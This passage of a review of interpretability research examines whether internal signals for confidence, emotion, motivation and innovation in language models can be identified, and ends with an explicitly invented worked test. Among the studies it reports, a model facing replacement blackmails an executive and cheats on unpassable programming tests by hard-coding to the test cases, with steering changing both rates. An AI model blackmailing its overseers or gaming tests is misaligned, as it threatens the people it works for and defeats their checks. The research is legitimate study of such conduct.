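This is a fairly literal confidence pathway, since identified attention heads influence an identified neuron, which changes the output probabilities. But the pathway regulates certainty about the next token, and a model can be certain of the next word in a false sentence. Kumaran and colleagues observe that the work on these neurons did not explain how a model computes the confidence signals the neurons act on.

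### Changing confidence without improving answers

Increasing a signal that predicts correctness does not necessarily make a model more accurate. Yadav, Patro and Agneeswaran (2027) tested this in *Unsure but Certain* using LLaDA 8B, a diffusion language model. Diffusion language models start with a row of blanks and fill them in over several steps, not necessarily from left to right.

Swapping some of the letters in mathematical word problems reduced LLaDA's accuracy from 56.0% to 37.3%, but its average confidence only fell from 0.988 to 0.982. Its confidence also poorly predicted which answers were right, with an AUROC of 0.575. A linear probe on the activations for the answer did better, with an AUROC of 0.665.

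They then steered the answer's activations along the probe's direction on 200 of the altered problems. Each unit of steering towards "correct" raised the probe's score by 1 but lowered the log-probability of the model's existing answer by 0.0016. This made LLaDA very slightly less certain of its answer, by a similar amount whether that answer was right or wrong. Random vectors of the same length raised the log-probability by a smaller amount. Steering did not significantly change the probability of the right answer, or LLaDA's accuracy when it wrote new answers to 100 problems.

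Yadav and colleagues take this as evidence that the model uses the direction causally. The comparison with random vectors supports that reading, but the effect is tiny. Changing the steering from −4 to 4 would raise the probe's estimate that a borderline answer is right from about 2% to 98%, while the model's probability for that answer would fall by only about 1.3%. The direction is much more useful for selecting answers than for improving them. When the researchers kept the half of the answers with the highest probe scores, 49.5% were wrong, compared with 57.5% when they selected by the model's own confidence.

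## Internal evidence on motivation and innovation

Unlike confidence, motivation has no right answers to compare it with, so researchers have to test a motivation signal against what the model does.

### What a motivation signal would have to do

If motivation starts, directs and sustains behaviour, an internal motivation signal should meet three conditions that a feature tracking the word "motivation" need not meet. It should respond to incentives and not just to words about them, rising when a task offers a larger reward and falling when it requires more effort. Changing the signal should change which tasks the model chooses, how much work it does and how long it persists after setbacks. These effects should also carry over to new tasks, since a signal that only affected programming might just be part of how the model programs.

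The signal must also reflect more than confidence. Someone may keep working on a crossword because they expect to finish it or because they want the prize. Harder clues would weaken the expectation, and a bigger prize would strengthen the desire. An experiment that changes only the likelihood of success therefore can't show whether the signal reflects expectation or desire.

The closest experiments tested for emotions, pain and pleasure, reward, or expected success, which all affect motivation in people, but not for motivation itself.

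### Emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about characters who feel one of 171 emotions, such as calm, desperate or inspired. The model wrote 12 stories on each of 100 topics for every emotion, and was told not to name the emotion or use synonyms for it. The researchers then ran the stories back through the model and averaged the residual stream for each emotion from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent. They subtracted the average across all the emotions from each emotion's average to get its vector, much as Lindsey did for "bread". They also removed the main directions along which activations vary in emotionally neutral dialogues, since these probably have little to do with emotion.

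The vectors respond to situations as well as to emotional words. When prompts implied an emotion without naming it, the matching vector was usually more active. The prompt for "desperate" came from a user with no savings and an eviction notice. In a stricter test, the researchers changed only the dose of Tylenol, a painkiller, that a user reported taking for back pain. As the dose rose to life-threatening levels, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less so. In a similar prompt, the "terrified" vector did not clearly distinguish 1,000 from 8,000 milligrams until later layers, where the model had combined the number with the rest of the sentence.

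The test with numbers is more informative than the one with stories. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) repeated the story analysis with static word vectors, which describe each word by the words that tend to appear near it in a large body of text. Averaging the vectors of a story's words ignores their order and doesn't require a language model. The original stories were not public, so Barenholtz used 709 stories about 12 emotions that another researcher had generated with the same prompt. The averages separated each emotion from the other eleven with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.88, and picked the right emotion 41 to 51% of the time, compared with about 8% for guessing. So a story's vocabulary can indicate its emotion even if the story never names it. Vocabulary does not explain the effect of the dose, where the words stay nearly the same, or the effects of steering.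 Barenholtz expects the best evidence about the model itself to come from those two kinds of experiment.

### Steering with emotions

Sofroniew and colleagues first tested whether the vectors affect preferences. They listed 64 activities, from explaining science to committing fraud, and asked the model to choose between the two activities in every possible pair. From the choices, they calculated an Elo rating for each activity, as chess federations do for players. If one activity's rating is d points higher than another's, the usual formula for the chance that it wins is

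P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

The researchers then added an emotion vector to the tokens that described half of the activities. The "blissful" vector raised the ratings of those activities by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. Under the Elo formula, if the model had chosen an activity over an alternative 50% of the time, it would choose that activity about 77% of the time with "blissful" and 15% with "hostile". Across 35 vectors, the effect of steering correlated at 0.85 with how closely each vector's activation without steering had followed the model's preferences.

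The steering may have led the model to choose a more pleasant activity than the one in the prompt, rather than strengthened its preference for the same activity. The added vector was half as long as the typical residual stream, compared with at most 6% as long in the experiment on abstention. In the study's own examples, steering with "blissful" at a strength of 0.3 led the model to describe defrauding elderly people as "a delightful and heartwarming activity". At 0.5, the strength used in the preference test, the reply was about making someone's day brighter and no longer mentioned fraud.

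A vector's natural activity is also an imperfect guide to preference. The "blissful" vector was about as active for working on something boring as for receiving genuine thanks, although the boring work had a rating of 1,159 and the thanks had a rating of 2,334. As in the study by Nahum and colleagues, the model only stated its choices and never did the activities.

Much weaker steering changed what the model did in longer scenarios. In one, an early version of Sonnet 4.5 played a company's email assistant that was about to be replaced, and learned that the executive in charge was having an affair. The researchers used the early version because the final one was too likely to recognise the scenario as a test. Without steering, the model blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs. Adding the "desperate" vector at 5% of the stream's length raised the rate to 72%. Subtracting it, or adding "calm",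 lowered the rate to 0%.

The other main scenario was a set of seven programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass. The model cheated about 5% of the time when the researchers subtracted the "desperate" vector at 10% of the stream's length, and about 70% of the time when they added it at the same strength. Without steering, the vector's activity rose as the model's attempts failed and fell once a cheating solution passed. In a separate programming session, the vector became active when the model wrote that it had used 501,000 tokens and still had work to do. This is some evidence that the vector responds to setbacks and shrinking resources.

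General disruption can't explain these results, because "desperate" and "calm" had opposite effects at the same strength. "Happy" and "sad" both reduced blackmail, so the results can't be explained just by bad feelings causing bad conduct. A little anger increased blackmail, but a lot led the model to tell the whole company about the affair, which destroyed its leverage.

However, neither blackmail nor cheating measures effort. A model that cheats after steering with "desperate" may have become more eager to pass the tests, less concerned about honesty, or more likely to write what a desperate character would do. The number of honest attempts the model made before it cheated or gave up would be a more useful measure of motivation.

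### Whether the state lasts

Motivation sustains behaviour, but these vectors mostly track the emotion relevant to the words the model is reading or about to write, no matter whose emotion it is. In the blackmail scenario, the "desperate" vector was active while the model read the executive's plea for secrecy, and again when the assistant planned its threat. A high reading therefore doesn't establish that the desperation is the assistant's.

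Sofroniew and colleagues also looked for a lasting emotional state. They trained a classifier on dialogues in which characters hid their emotions or talked about something else. When a character with an unexpressed emotion discussed a neutral topic, the classifier chose the correct one of 15 emotions 39% of the time, compared with 7% for guessing. But in ordinary documents, the passages that activated it most had little emotional content, so the researchers doubted that it had found a lasting emotion. They point out that a transformer can use attention to retrieve information from earlier tokens, so it might not need to keep a state active. The same applies to motivation, since a model could be persistent by reliably retrieving its goal after every setback.

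*Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, published in June 2026, sets a stricter standard. It finds partial support for the idea that models interpret situations as emotions do, but no evidence that these interpretations reorganise attention, the speed of decisions or motivation. The steering results don't contradict the finding on motivation. Steering with "desperate" changed the model's conduct over a whole task, but in the blackmail test the researchers sustained the state by adding the vector throughout the scenario. The results therefore show how the state would affect conduct if it lasted, but they don't show that it lasts without steering.

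Other writers disagree about how much the study found. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) accepts that the vectors influence behaviour, but treats them as evidence of emotion concepts rather than complete artificial emotions. The Transmitter's *What can AI teach us about ‘emotions’?* suggests that Claude's equivalents of emotions help it solve complex problems adaptively. That would be the kind of reorganisation the June paper finds missing. The programming experiment can't establish it, because its tasks had no honest solution.

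Sofroniew and colleagues conclude that the model represents emotion concepts and that these affect its behaviour, but they leave open whether it feels anything. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary for general readers, compares the model to a method actor whose ideas about a character's feelings influence the performance. On that account, the concept "desperate" could make a model act like a driven character even if it has no general level of drive that varies from task to task.

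### Pain, pleasure and points

In *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs*, Bianco and Shiller (2026) used a task closer to a test of incentives. They told Google's Gemma 2 9B to earn as many points as possible by choosing 1, 2 or 3, with each choice earning that number of points. Some prompts added that choosing 3 would cause pain, and others that choosing 2 would cause pleasure. The prompts gave the intensity as a number from 1 to 10 or in words such as "mild" and "excruciating". The model almost always avoided 3 when it came with pain, and often chose 2 when it came with pleasure.

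The researchers looked for this information in the first 16 of the model's 42 layers. Linear probes separated pain prompts from pleasure prompts perfectly, starting in the first layers. The probes also predicted the numerical intensity, explaining up to 81% of the variance for pain and 87% for pleasure at the best positions.

These figures are weak evidence about motivation. The researchers tested the probes on their training prompts, and the formats they describe produce only 36 different prompts, so few that a probe could probably have separated them under almost any labels. Each prompt also contains either "pain" or "pleasure". A classifier that only counted words and pairs of words had an AUROC of 0.74 when the researchers ignored whether its predictions were reversed. That is puzzlingly low, since one word should have been enough for a perfect score. Bianco and Shiller sensibly treat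 the probes' perfect separation as evidence that the information is accessible, not that the model has a valence variable that goes beyond the wording.

The researchers intervened on the model's activations to test whether it uses the information. They steered along the difference between the average activations for pleasure and pain, and measured the choice by the margin, the logit of 2 minus the logit of 3. Without steering, the average margin was 1.25, which corresponds to a 78% chance of choosing 2 over 3. Adding 200 units of this direction in the last of the 16 layers raised the margin to 2.19, or about 90%. Subtracting 200 units lowered it to −0.31, or about 42%. Adding or subtracting one or two units had almost no effect. Two layers earlier, the effect reversed, and steering towards pleasure made 2 less likely.

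For comparison, the researchers steered along a direction constructed to favour 2 over 3. This changed the margin by 50 to 59 points, which confirms that the method worked. The comparison doesn't show whether the valence direction has a larger effect than a random direction of the same length.

Replacing the activations at the final token with the average for pain or for pleasure left the margin at exactly 1.25. Removing the valence direction there lowered it by only 0.125. The 26 later layers could have retrieved the information from earlier tokens, so these results don't rule out a valence signal elsewhere. But they provide little evidence that the model's choice depends on the valence direction at that position. The largest steering effect, about 2 points either way, came from the attention output one layer earlier, and swapping activations there suggested that many heads each contribute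 a little.

### Rewarded and punished moves in a maze

Words such as "pain" and "desperate" carry associations from human writing. Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis*, tried to study reward without those associations. They trained language models to move in four directions through a maze of emoji, using reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded choices more likely. A ruler emoji earned a reward, a card index brought a punishment, and a receipt did neither.

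If a stands for the average activation for each kind of move, the two vectors are

v(reward) = a(ruler) − [a(card index) + a(receipt)] / 2

v(punishment) = a(card index) − [a(ruler) + a(receipt)] / 2

After training, these vectors point in nearly opposite directions. This is partly due to the formulas, because each subtracts what the other adds. If the three averages were equally far apart, the cosine between the vectors would be −0.5 even without a common axis. But in the discussion below *How's it going?*, a summary of the work, Han reports that the vectors are still opposite when both subtract only the average for the receipt. Three equally distant averages would then give a cosine of +0.5, so the formula doesn't explain the result. *functional wellbeing*, an outside extension of the experiment, also found that the angle between the vectors grows as a chat model learns the maze.

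The researchers then steered models with the vectors on unrelated tasks. The punishment vector made models describe themselves more negatively, refuse more requests, express more uncertainty and repeatedly abandon their lines of reasoning. The reward vector had the opposite effects. The pattern was the same when a different emoji earned the reward, and in most of the experiments that replaced reinforcement learning with supervised finetuning, which trains a model on examples of correct moves.

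The vectors from a trained model also worked in a copy that had not been trained on the maze. Han and colleagues infer that training used an axis that already existed. They call this axis functional welfare, an estimate of how well or badly things are going relative to the system's goals, and make no claim about experience.

Refusing a request or abandoning an approach is much closer to motivation than naming an emotion. But a model might also do either because it expects to fail. Han and colleagues found that the axis separates right from wrong answers to mathematics and general-knowledge questions, even among answers with similar confidence. They conclude that it tracks more than confidence. That conclusion depends on how well they measured confidence, since the axis might be a better estimate of the chance of being right than their measure is.

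There is also no clear sign that reward created a lasting desire. The models learned to reach the ruler, the rewarded emoji, and the training involved an axis with broad effects. But in the same discussion, Han doubts that the trained models like the ruler outside the maze, though the team did not study this rigorously.

### Expected success and persistence

Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026), in *The Value Axis*, looked for an estimate of whether a model's current approach will achieve its goal. They used 300 simulated conversations in which an assistant had to discover a hidden rule for rewriting paragraphs. For example, if the rule was to include a dash, an assistant that had worked this out might write "I just ate a sandwich – and I absolutely loved it." The assistant meets the goal at the dash, so the researchers subtracted the average activation before the dash from the average after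 it. They averaged these differences over all the conversations to get the value axis for Qwen3-8B.

The axis distinguished text before success from text after it for 25 new rules, with an AUROC above 0.95. The successful part always came later in the paragraph, so this result could partly reflect position. Results from other tasks are more convincing. On problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for school students, readings on the axis dropped just before the model changed course. Correct programs also had higher readings than scrambled versions of them.

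Steering Qwen towards high value made it backtrack less and predict more often that its partial solution would succeed. Steering towards low value had the opposite effects. High-value steering also made Qwen answer "yes" less often when asked whether the answer would be incorrect, so the vector did not simply increase agreement.

Confidence explains the effects of steering towards high value better than motivation does, since someone who is sure of a solution has less reason to change it or justify it. This steering made the model stick to its approach, and on 225 programming problems it also produced shorter programs with fewer comments. Steering towards low value produced longer programs with rambling explanations. The persistence could look like motivation, but a motivation signal ought to increase persistence without reducing effort.

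Raising the value of an option while the model read a list did not make the model choose that option more often. This also supports Jiang and colleagues' view that the axis reflects the assistant's confidence in its own course of action, not the attractiveness of what it is reading about. Training can nevertheless connect the two. After the team trained 50 copies of the model to prefer a particular word, such as "grapefruit", the share of trials in which that word had the highest reading among the options rose from 21% to 36%. When the researchers told such models to use the preferred word in the names of functions and variables, the programs had fewer comments. The learned preference therefore affected an unrelated task by making the model act more confident, not by making it work harder.

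### How far these signals stand in for motivation

The table compares the four kinds of signal with the requirements for motivation.

| Signal | Response to incentives or setbacks | Effect on choices | Effect on effort or persistence | Effects on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion vectors | "Desperate" rises after failures | Large, including on cheating and blackmail | Not measured separately from cheating | Yes |
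| Pain–pleasure direction | Intensity can be decoded, but the wording may explain it | Small, and only with strong steering | Not tested | Not tested |
| Welfare axis | Separates rewarded from punished moves after maze training | Changes how often models refuse | Changes backtracking | Yes |
| Value axis | Rises after success and falls before a change of approach | None when applied to an option in a list | Less backtracking, but also shorter programs | Yes |

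Emotion vectors come closest to a motivation signal on choice, and the welfare and value axes come closest on persistence. Together, these results don't establish that models have a motivation signal, because no single direction has shown the whole pattern. The missing evidence is mostly about incentives. A signal that changed persistence in these experiments could have been an estimate of the chance of success, and none of the experiments varied the payoff for equally difficult tasks to test whether the signal and the model's effort rose together.

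Research on behaviour gives some reason to keep looking. *AI Wellbeing* reports that models try to end bad experiences when they can, and that several measures of what is good or bad for them agree more closely in larger models. *Desiderata for functional welfare experiments on LLMs* cites an experiment in which Gemma 3 acted increasingly frustrated as its answers were repeatedly rejected. A motivational state could produce both behaviours, but so could a learned script for how people respond to criticism.

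### New, useful or merely random

These experiments do not isolate an internal variable for innovation, but the researchers weren't looking for one, so this is only weak evidence that no such variable exists. However, some of the results resemble innovation closely enough to be mistaken for it.

Judging by its name, the "inspired" vector in Claude Sonnet 4.5 is the best candidate. It raises the logits of "inspired", "passion" and "creativity". However, when Sofroniew and colleagues grouped the 171 vectors by similarity, it was in the same group as "grateful", "kind" and "loving". The stories used to derive it are also about people who redesign a company or return to writing, so the vector may partly represent creative projects as a subject. The researchers tested whether it made the model write about feeling inspired, and found that it did. Showing an effect on innovation would require evidence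 that it made the model's ideas newer and more useful.

The model also seems to prefer novelty. Creating "something that feels genuinely novel to you" had the fourth-highest rating of the 64 activities, at 2,446, compared with 1,404 for tedious work such as data entry. Brainstorming wild ideas ranked 17th, although it had the highest "blissful" reading. These preferences for creative work don't show whether the model's ideas are good.

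Randomness is easier to confuse with innovation, because it really does make output more unusual. Suppose that someone asks a model for a use for a brick, and that it can answer "doorstop", which is common, "bed-warmer", which is unusual but works if the brick is hot, or "umbrella", which is useless. With invented logits of 4, 2 and 1, and each answer as a single token, the probabilities at two temperatures are:

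| Answer | Logit | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doorstop | 4 | 84% | 63% |
| Bed-warmer | 2 | 11% | 23% |
| Umbrella | 1 | 4% | 14% |

Raising the temperature more than doubles the proportion of unusual answers, from about 16% to 37%. It also doubles the chance of the useful unusual answer. But the model's scores for the three ideas do not change, and the share of unusual answers that are useful falls from 73% to 62%. Someone who measured only novelty would conclude that the model had become more creative.

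Researchers could make the same mistake when they look inside the network. Entropy neurons rescale all the logits together, much as a change of temperature does. Researchers searching for neurons that make answers more unusual could easily find one of these and label it an innovation neuron, though its effect would not be specific to naming uses for a brick.

Steering towards low value creates a similar problem. It makes Qwen abandon its approach and explore others, which might lead to more original solutions or might make it discard a good one for no reason. Counting the changes of direction doesn't distinguish these outcomes, and Jiang and colleagues didn't score the results for originality.

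Researchers need to measure usefulness just as carefully. In one of the impossible programming tasks, Claude had to add up long lists of numbers faster than an ordinary program could. When steered with "desperate", it noticed that the test lists were evenly spaced, checked ten entries and used a formula for the total. The solution was ingenious and passed the tests, but it would give a wrong total for a list that was evenly spaced only at the entries it checked. On this task, the steering raised the rate of cheating from 30% to 100%. If researchers had measured innovation by counting unusual solutions that passed the tests, desperation would have appeared to increase it.

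A fairer experiment would score novelty and usefulness separately, using usefulness checks the model had not seen. It would also compare steering with added randomness. Researchers could raise the unsteered model's temperature until its answers were as unusual as the steered model's, then count how many of the unusual answers from each model were useful. In the brick example, if steering also produced 37% unusual answers but 80% of those were useful instead of 62%, it would have done something that a higher temperature could not.

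## A step-by-step test of one motivation claim

Suppose someone claims that a language model "allocates 40% of its processing to motivation". The six steps below test that claim on an imaginary model, M. All of M's results are invented, but the findings from named works are real.

The steps follow the reporting procedure in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*. Researchers first state what they want to explain and what kind of explanation they will accept. They then report how much the best explanation leaves unexplained, whether other explanations fit equally well, how uncertain the result is, how it compares with null models and how far the claim extends.

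### Step 1: Choose one quantity and one total

"Allocates" could refer to several different shares, so the researchers have to pick one. They choose the share of activation variance that lies along one direction v in M's residual stream after layer 20:

share = variance of v·h / total variance of h

The vector v has length 1, and h is the residual stream at the last token before M decides whether to go on with a task. The total variance is the sum of the variances of h's 4,096 entries. A random direction would account for 1/4,096 of it on average, or about 0.02%, so 40% would be remarkable. But a direction could account for a large share because it tracks something mundane, such as the type of task. The other steps test whether v has anything to do with motivation.

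The researchers also need a behaviour for v to explain, and they choose persistence. *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) defines persistence as staying with a boring, slow or frustrating task until it is complete, and distinguishes it from perfectionism and overwork. The researchers therefore give M solvable puzzles of four types (ciphers, logic grids, number sequences and timetables). After each wrong answer, M can try again or stop. They don't count choices after a right answer, because trying again then would be closer to perfectionism.

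The claim is now that when version 1.2 of M makes a choice in these puzzles, 40% of the activation variance after layer 20 lies along a direction that represents motivation.

### Step 2: Change only the incentive

Each puzzle appears in two versions that differ only in whether a right answer earns 10 points or 90. M loses 5 points for each further attempt and is told to finish with as many points as possible. The difficulty is equal because both versions use the same puzzles. The required length is also equal, because M has to write about 100 words whether it tries again or stops. If it stops, it summarises what it has tried.

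The points are part of the rules because merely mentioning an incentive may have no effect. In *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026), incentives that only restated a model's existing objective had almost no effect in four tasks, but the $1,000 promise in the study by Nahum and colleagues changed which tasks models chose. Researchers should therefore check that their incentive changes behavior before they look for its internal effects. In the invented results, M tries again 55% of the time for 90 points and 45% for 10.

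If p is M's chance of solving the puzzle on the next attempt, its expected gain from trying again is

gain = p × reward − 5

When p is 0.2, the gain is −3 points with the small reward and 13 with the large one. When p is 0.6, even the small reward justifies another attempt. To separate the effects of confidence and reward, the researchers add easier puzzles and offer both rewards for them. A motivation signal in M should rise with the reward among equally difficult puzzles, and a confidence signal should be higher for easy puzzles at either reward. *Artificial Effort* (2026) uses a similar two-by-two design, in which models do tasks with or without a promise of money and with or without a human persona.

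A larger reward may also encourage guessing. *When the Text Is Silent* (2026) tested models that label texts and can answer "cannot determine". Offering money for any other answer raised the rate of unsupported occupation labels from 17.0% to 29.3%, and threatening to remove the annotator for low accuracy raised it to 25.7%. The researchers should therefore check that M's further attempts contain new work on the puzzle, because a guess also counts as trying again.

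### Step 3: Predict persistence on unfamiliar puzzles

The researchers train a linear probe to predict from h whether M will try again. They train it on ciphers and logic grids and test it on number sequences and timetables. The probe's weights, scaled to length 1, give the direction v.

Testing on other kinds of task matters because a probe can learn something specific to its training data. In *How Much is Left?*, Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict how many tokens a model had left to write. Probes trained on natural-language questions beat a constant guess on 29 of 44 combinations of model and unfamiliar dataset, while those trained on simple counting tasks did so on only 2 of 28.

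In the invented test, 400 choices are split evenly between trying again and stopping, and the probe predicts them with an AUROC of 0.78. The researchers compare this with three alternatives:

- **Shuffled labels.** A probe trained on randomly reassigned labels scores 0.50, so the real probe depends on the true labels.
- **Random networks.** Probes on 20 copies of M with random weights average 0.70, perhaps because phrases such as "I'm stuck" in M's earlier attempts help them.
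- **Words alone.** A classifier receives only the number of times each word appears. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, used one to check a dataset for probes that try to detect whether a model recognises a test. It separated the two kinds of prompt with an AUROC of 0.993, so a high probe score on that dataset is weak evidence of any such recognition.

These checks don't have to take much compute. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that 20 random networks can be enough for a p-value below 0.05.

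The researchers should also train a more flexible probe. If it scored 0.90, a single direction would be missing much of the available information about persistence, and they would need a different kind of explanation.

### Step 4: Steer and ablate

The researchers add v to M's residual stream while M works on new puzzles, then do the same with 20 random directions. They run M 1,000 times with each direction and 1,000 times without steering. In the invented results, steering with v raises persistence from 50% to 56%. The random directions raise it to 55% on average, perhaps because any disturbance makes M less likely to write the exact word that ends the task.

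Researchers usually compare vectors of equal length, but these may not disturb a model equally. In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) therefore scaled each vector until it changed the next-token probabilities on unrelated prompts by about the same amount. They studied a vector meant to stop Qwen3-14B from agreeing with users' mistakes. Even then, random directions had 26.5% of the vector's effect on average. Reversing the vector changed its effect from 4.23 to −3.90 on their scale, which general disruption wouldn't do. The researchers studying M should use both scaling methods and check that subtracting v makes M stop sooner.

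Researchers need many random directions because a single one may have an effect of its own. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), one random direction lowered the measured outcome by 6.6 percentage points at one strength, with a 95% interval of 1.9 to 11.2, and by 7.8 points at a higher strength.

The researchers should also either choose the layer, strength and position on the training puzzles and then keep them fixed, or run the same search over these settings for every random direction. *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) found that its vectors beat random ones by only 0.19 to 1.29 points on one language test. It explains that searching for the best settings can partly adapt even a random direction to the task.

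For the ablation, they replace each activation's component along v with its average. If M's response to the reward depends on v, the 10-point difference between large and small rewards should shrink. In the invented results, it falls only to 9 points.

### Step 5: Compare persistence with sentiment, confidence and length

A model that is about to keep working usually has more left to write, so a probe for persistence might be detecting length instead. Merzouk and colleagues predicted the length of a reply from activations at the end of the prompt. Adding their probe's direction to Llama 3.1 8B's activations, or subtracting it, changed the average reply from 227 tokens to as many as 283 or as few as 155. They acknowledge that they didn't compare it with random directions, but the result is a good reason to measure length in any study of persistence.

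M has to write about 100 words, but its replies still vary in length. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) controls for length by sorting responses into five groups by word count and comparing them within each group. When the researchers do this with M, the probe's AUROC falls from 0.78 to 0.72.

They also measure what else steering changes. To put the outcomes on one scale, they divide each change by the outcome's standard deviation without steering:

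standardised change = change / standard deviation

A choice that goes each way half the time has a standard deviation of 50 percentage points, so a 6-point rise in persistence is a change of 6/50 = 0.12 standard deviations. If steering also makes replies 6 words longer, and reply length has a standard deviation of 20 words, then length changes by 0.30 standard deviations, and v affects length more than it affects persistence. The researchers do the same calculation for the tone of M's replies and for its estimated chance of solving the puzzle.

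Incentives can change style in the same way. *Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025) gave an OpenAI model the same mathematics problems with praise for either caution or competence. Praise for caution led to more hedging and about 550 more characters of hidden reasoning. Accuracy was identical at the medium reasoning setting. At the high setting, it was 79% compared with 67%, a difference of only three answers, since each figure comes from 24 runs.

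Finally, the puzzles should include some where the penalty for another attempt is larger than the reward for a right answer. If steering makes M continue with these too, v may only make it more likely to choose "try again". Luo and colleagues found a similar problem with their vectors. In three of four combinations of model and measure, steering improved the score when the user was wrong but lowered it when the user was right, so it seems to have increased a tendency to disagree more than a concern for the facts.

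### Step 6: Repeat with other prompts and models

A probe's result may depend heavily on how researchers word the prompts. Noël built 36 probes for each of four Qwen models by changing only the text around the same tasks. Depending on the wording, the correlation between model size and score ranged from −0.99 to 0.94. Differences between the models accounted for only 0.8% of the variance in scores.

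To work out what would make such scores more reliable, Noël used

reliability = V(model) / [V(model) + V(model × prompt)/k + V(model × item)/n + V(rest)/(kn)]

Each V is a variance, k is the number of wordings and n is the number of sets of test items. V(model × prompt) is large when different wordings put the models in a different order. With one wording and one set of items, the reliability was 0.018, where 1 is perfect. Unlimited items would raise it only to 0.021, while unlimited wordings would raise it to 0.541. Noël estimates that comparing models takes about nine wordings, if the models differ as much as published scores suggest. These figures come from one small family of models, and the reliability varied considerably between families. Even so, another thousand puzzles for M would not make up for using only one set of instructions.

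The researchers therefore write ten versions of the instructions, some with a payoff other than points, and repeat the study on two other models. They train a new probe for each model because the same direction can mean different things in different models. They calculate confidence intervals by resampling whole versions of the instructions as well as puzzles.

Researchers must also correct for the number of tests. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, the 95% intervals for steering in each direction excluded zero at one strength. After correction, both p-values were 0.0549, so neither effect met the study's criterion.

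### Why the invented result fails

The middle column shows the results for M. The last column shows numbers that would support a weaker claim. Both are invented.

| Test | Result for M | Result that would support a weaker claim |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on new types of puzzle | 0.78 (random networks 0.70) | 0.88 (random networks 0.62) |
| Same probe, controlling for length | 0.72 (random networks not measured) | 0.85 (random networks 0.60) |
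| Change in persistence from steering | +6 points (random directions +5) | +20 points (random directions +2) |
| Change from steering the opposite way | Not measured | −18 points |
| Effect of the larger reward, before and after ablation | 10 points, then 9 | 10 points, then 3 |
| Standardised change from steering | Persistence 0.12, length 0.30 | Persistence 0.40, length 0.05 |
| Share of activation variance along v | 1.5% | 1.5% |

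An AUROC of 0.78 is 0.28 better than guessing, but the random networks also beat guessing by 0.20, about 71% as much. Controlling for length lowers the probe's AUROC to 0.72, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.67 to 0.77 if the 400 choices are independent. We can't compare this directly with the random networks' 0.70, because the researchers didn't control for length in those networks. If the random networks also fell by 0.06, the trained network would keep its advantage of 0.08, but if they stayed at 0.70, its advantage would shrink to 0.02. The researchers need to apply the length control to the random networks to find out how much of the advantage remains.

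The steering result would look like a success without the random directions. The 6-point rise has a 95% interval of about 2 to 10 points, which excludes zero. But random directions produce 5 points on average, and the extra point could easily be chance. Suppose that 8 of the 20 random directions raised persistence by at least 6 points. Then

p = (1 + 8) / (20 + 1) ≈ 0.43

so v is not unusual. Ablating it barely weakens M's response to the reward, although M could have another copy of the information. And since steering affects length more than persistence, there is little reason to call v a motivation direction.

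With better results, the study could support a claim weaker than motivation, depending on which numbers changed. If only the two probe results improved to the values in the last column, the researchers could say that M's trained layers add information that helps predict whether it will try again. If the steering, ablation and length results improved as well, they could say that v partly controls persistence on these puzzles, including how persistence responds to rewards. To call that motivation, they would still need to show that confidence doesn't explain the effect and that it extends to other tasks and payoffs.

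Even then, the 40% figure would be wrong, since the measured share is 1.5%. A measured share of 40% would support only the narrow statement from step 1, about one layer at one moment, not a claim about all of M's processing.

The share may not have a single value. Luo and colleagues found that directions with a cosine of about 0.3 to their vector had 73% of its effect on average, so quite different directions can have similar effects. Following *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, the researchers should report every direction they can't rule out. If those directions had shares between 0.5% and 6%, the researchers should give that range as the result.

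### What each level of access permits

| Access | Possible tests | What researchers still can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Chat only | Change incentives and wordings, count attempts, measure length and tone | Measure internal activity or change it |
| Output probabilities | Also measure how close the model was to choosing differently, and estimate its confidence | Find where the choice comes from |
| Open weights | Also train probes, steer, ablate and build random networks | Tell how training produced a direction |
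| Training checkpoints | Also compare the same direction before and after a stage of training | Tell which training examples caused a change, unless the data are public too |

Chat access is enough to reject some claims. If incentives never changed a model's persistence, there would be little reason to look for a motivation signal. But nobody could confirm the 40% figure from chat alone, because it is a share of a total inside the model. Researchers should also record the exact model version, since a company can replace the model behind a chatbot without changing the chatbot's name.

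Output probabilities make the behavioural tests more precise. If M chooses between "again" and "stop" with one token, a single calculation gives the exact probability of each for that prompt. An estimate from 1,000 sampled answers has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points when the probability is near 50%.

Outside researchers often can't run steps 3 and 4. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that most third-party evaluators can only send a model prompts and read its outputs. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that a company could let evaluators run some internal tests through a controlled interface without handing over the weights. Evaluators could then run both steps on a closed model if the interface supported recording activations and adding vectors to them.

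Testing a claim that training "reinforced" motivation requires checkpoints, which some developers now publish. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) lists checkpoints from each stage of post-training, and those in *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) cover every major stage from pretraining to reinforcement learning. Ai2, a research institute, released both the checkpoints and the training data for its Olmo 3 models. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) used about 20 checkpoints from each of several open models to find out when simple skills emerge. The same method could show when a persistence direction appears and whether its effect grows during a particular stage of training.

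### Questions for any published figure

- **What did the researchers measure?** Look for a formula or procedure that someone else could repeat.
- **In which model?** The answer should include the version, the layer and the tasks.
- **Out of what total?** A percentage needs a denominator, and the parts should not overlap.
- **Compared with what?** Random networks, random directions and simple explanations such as length should have gone through the same analysis.
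- **How uncertain is it?** The interval should reflect different prompts as well as different test items, and the researchers should say how many analyses they tried.
- **Where are the data?** Others need the prompts, the code and the individual results to check the figure.
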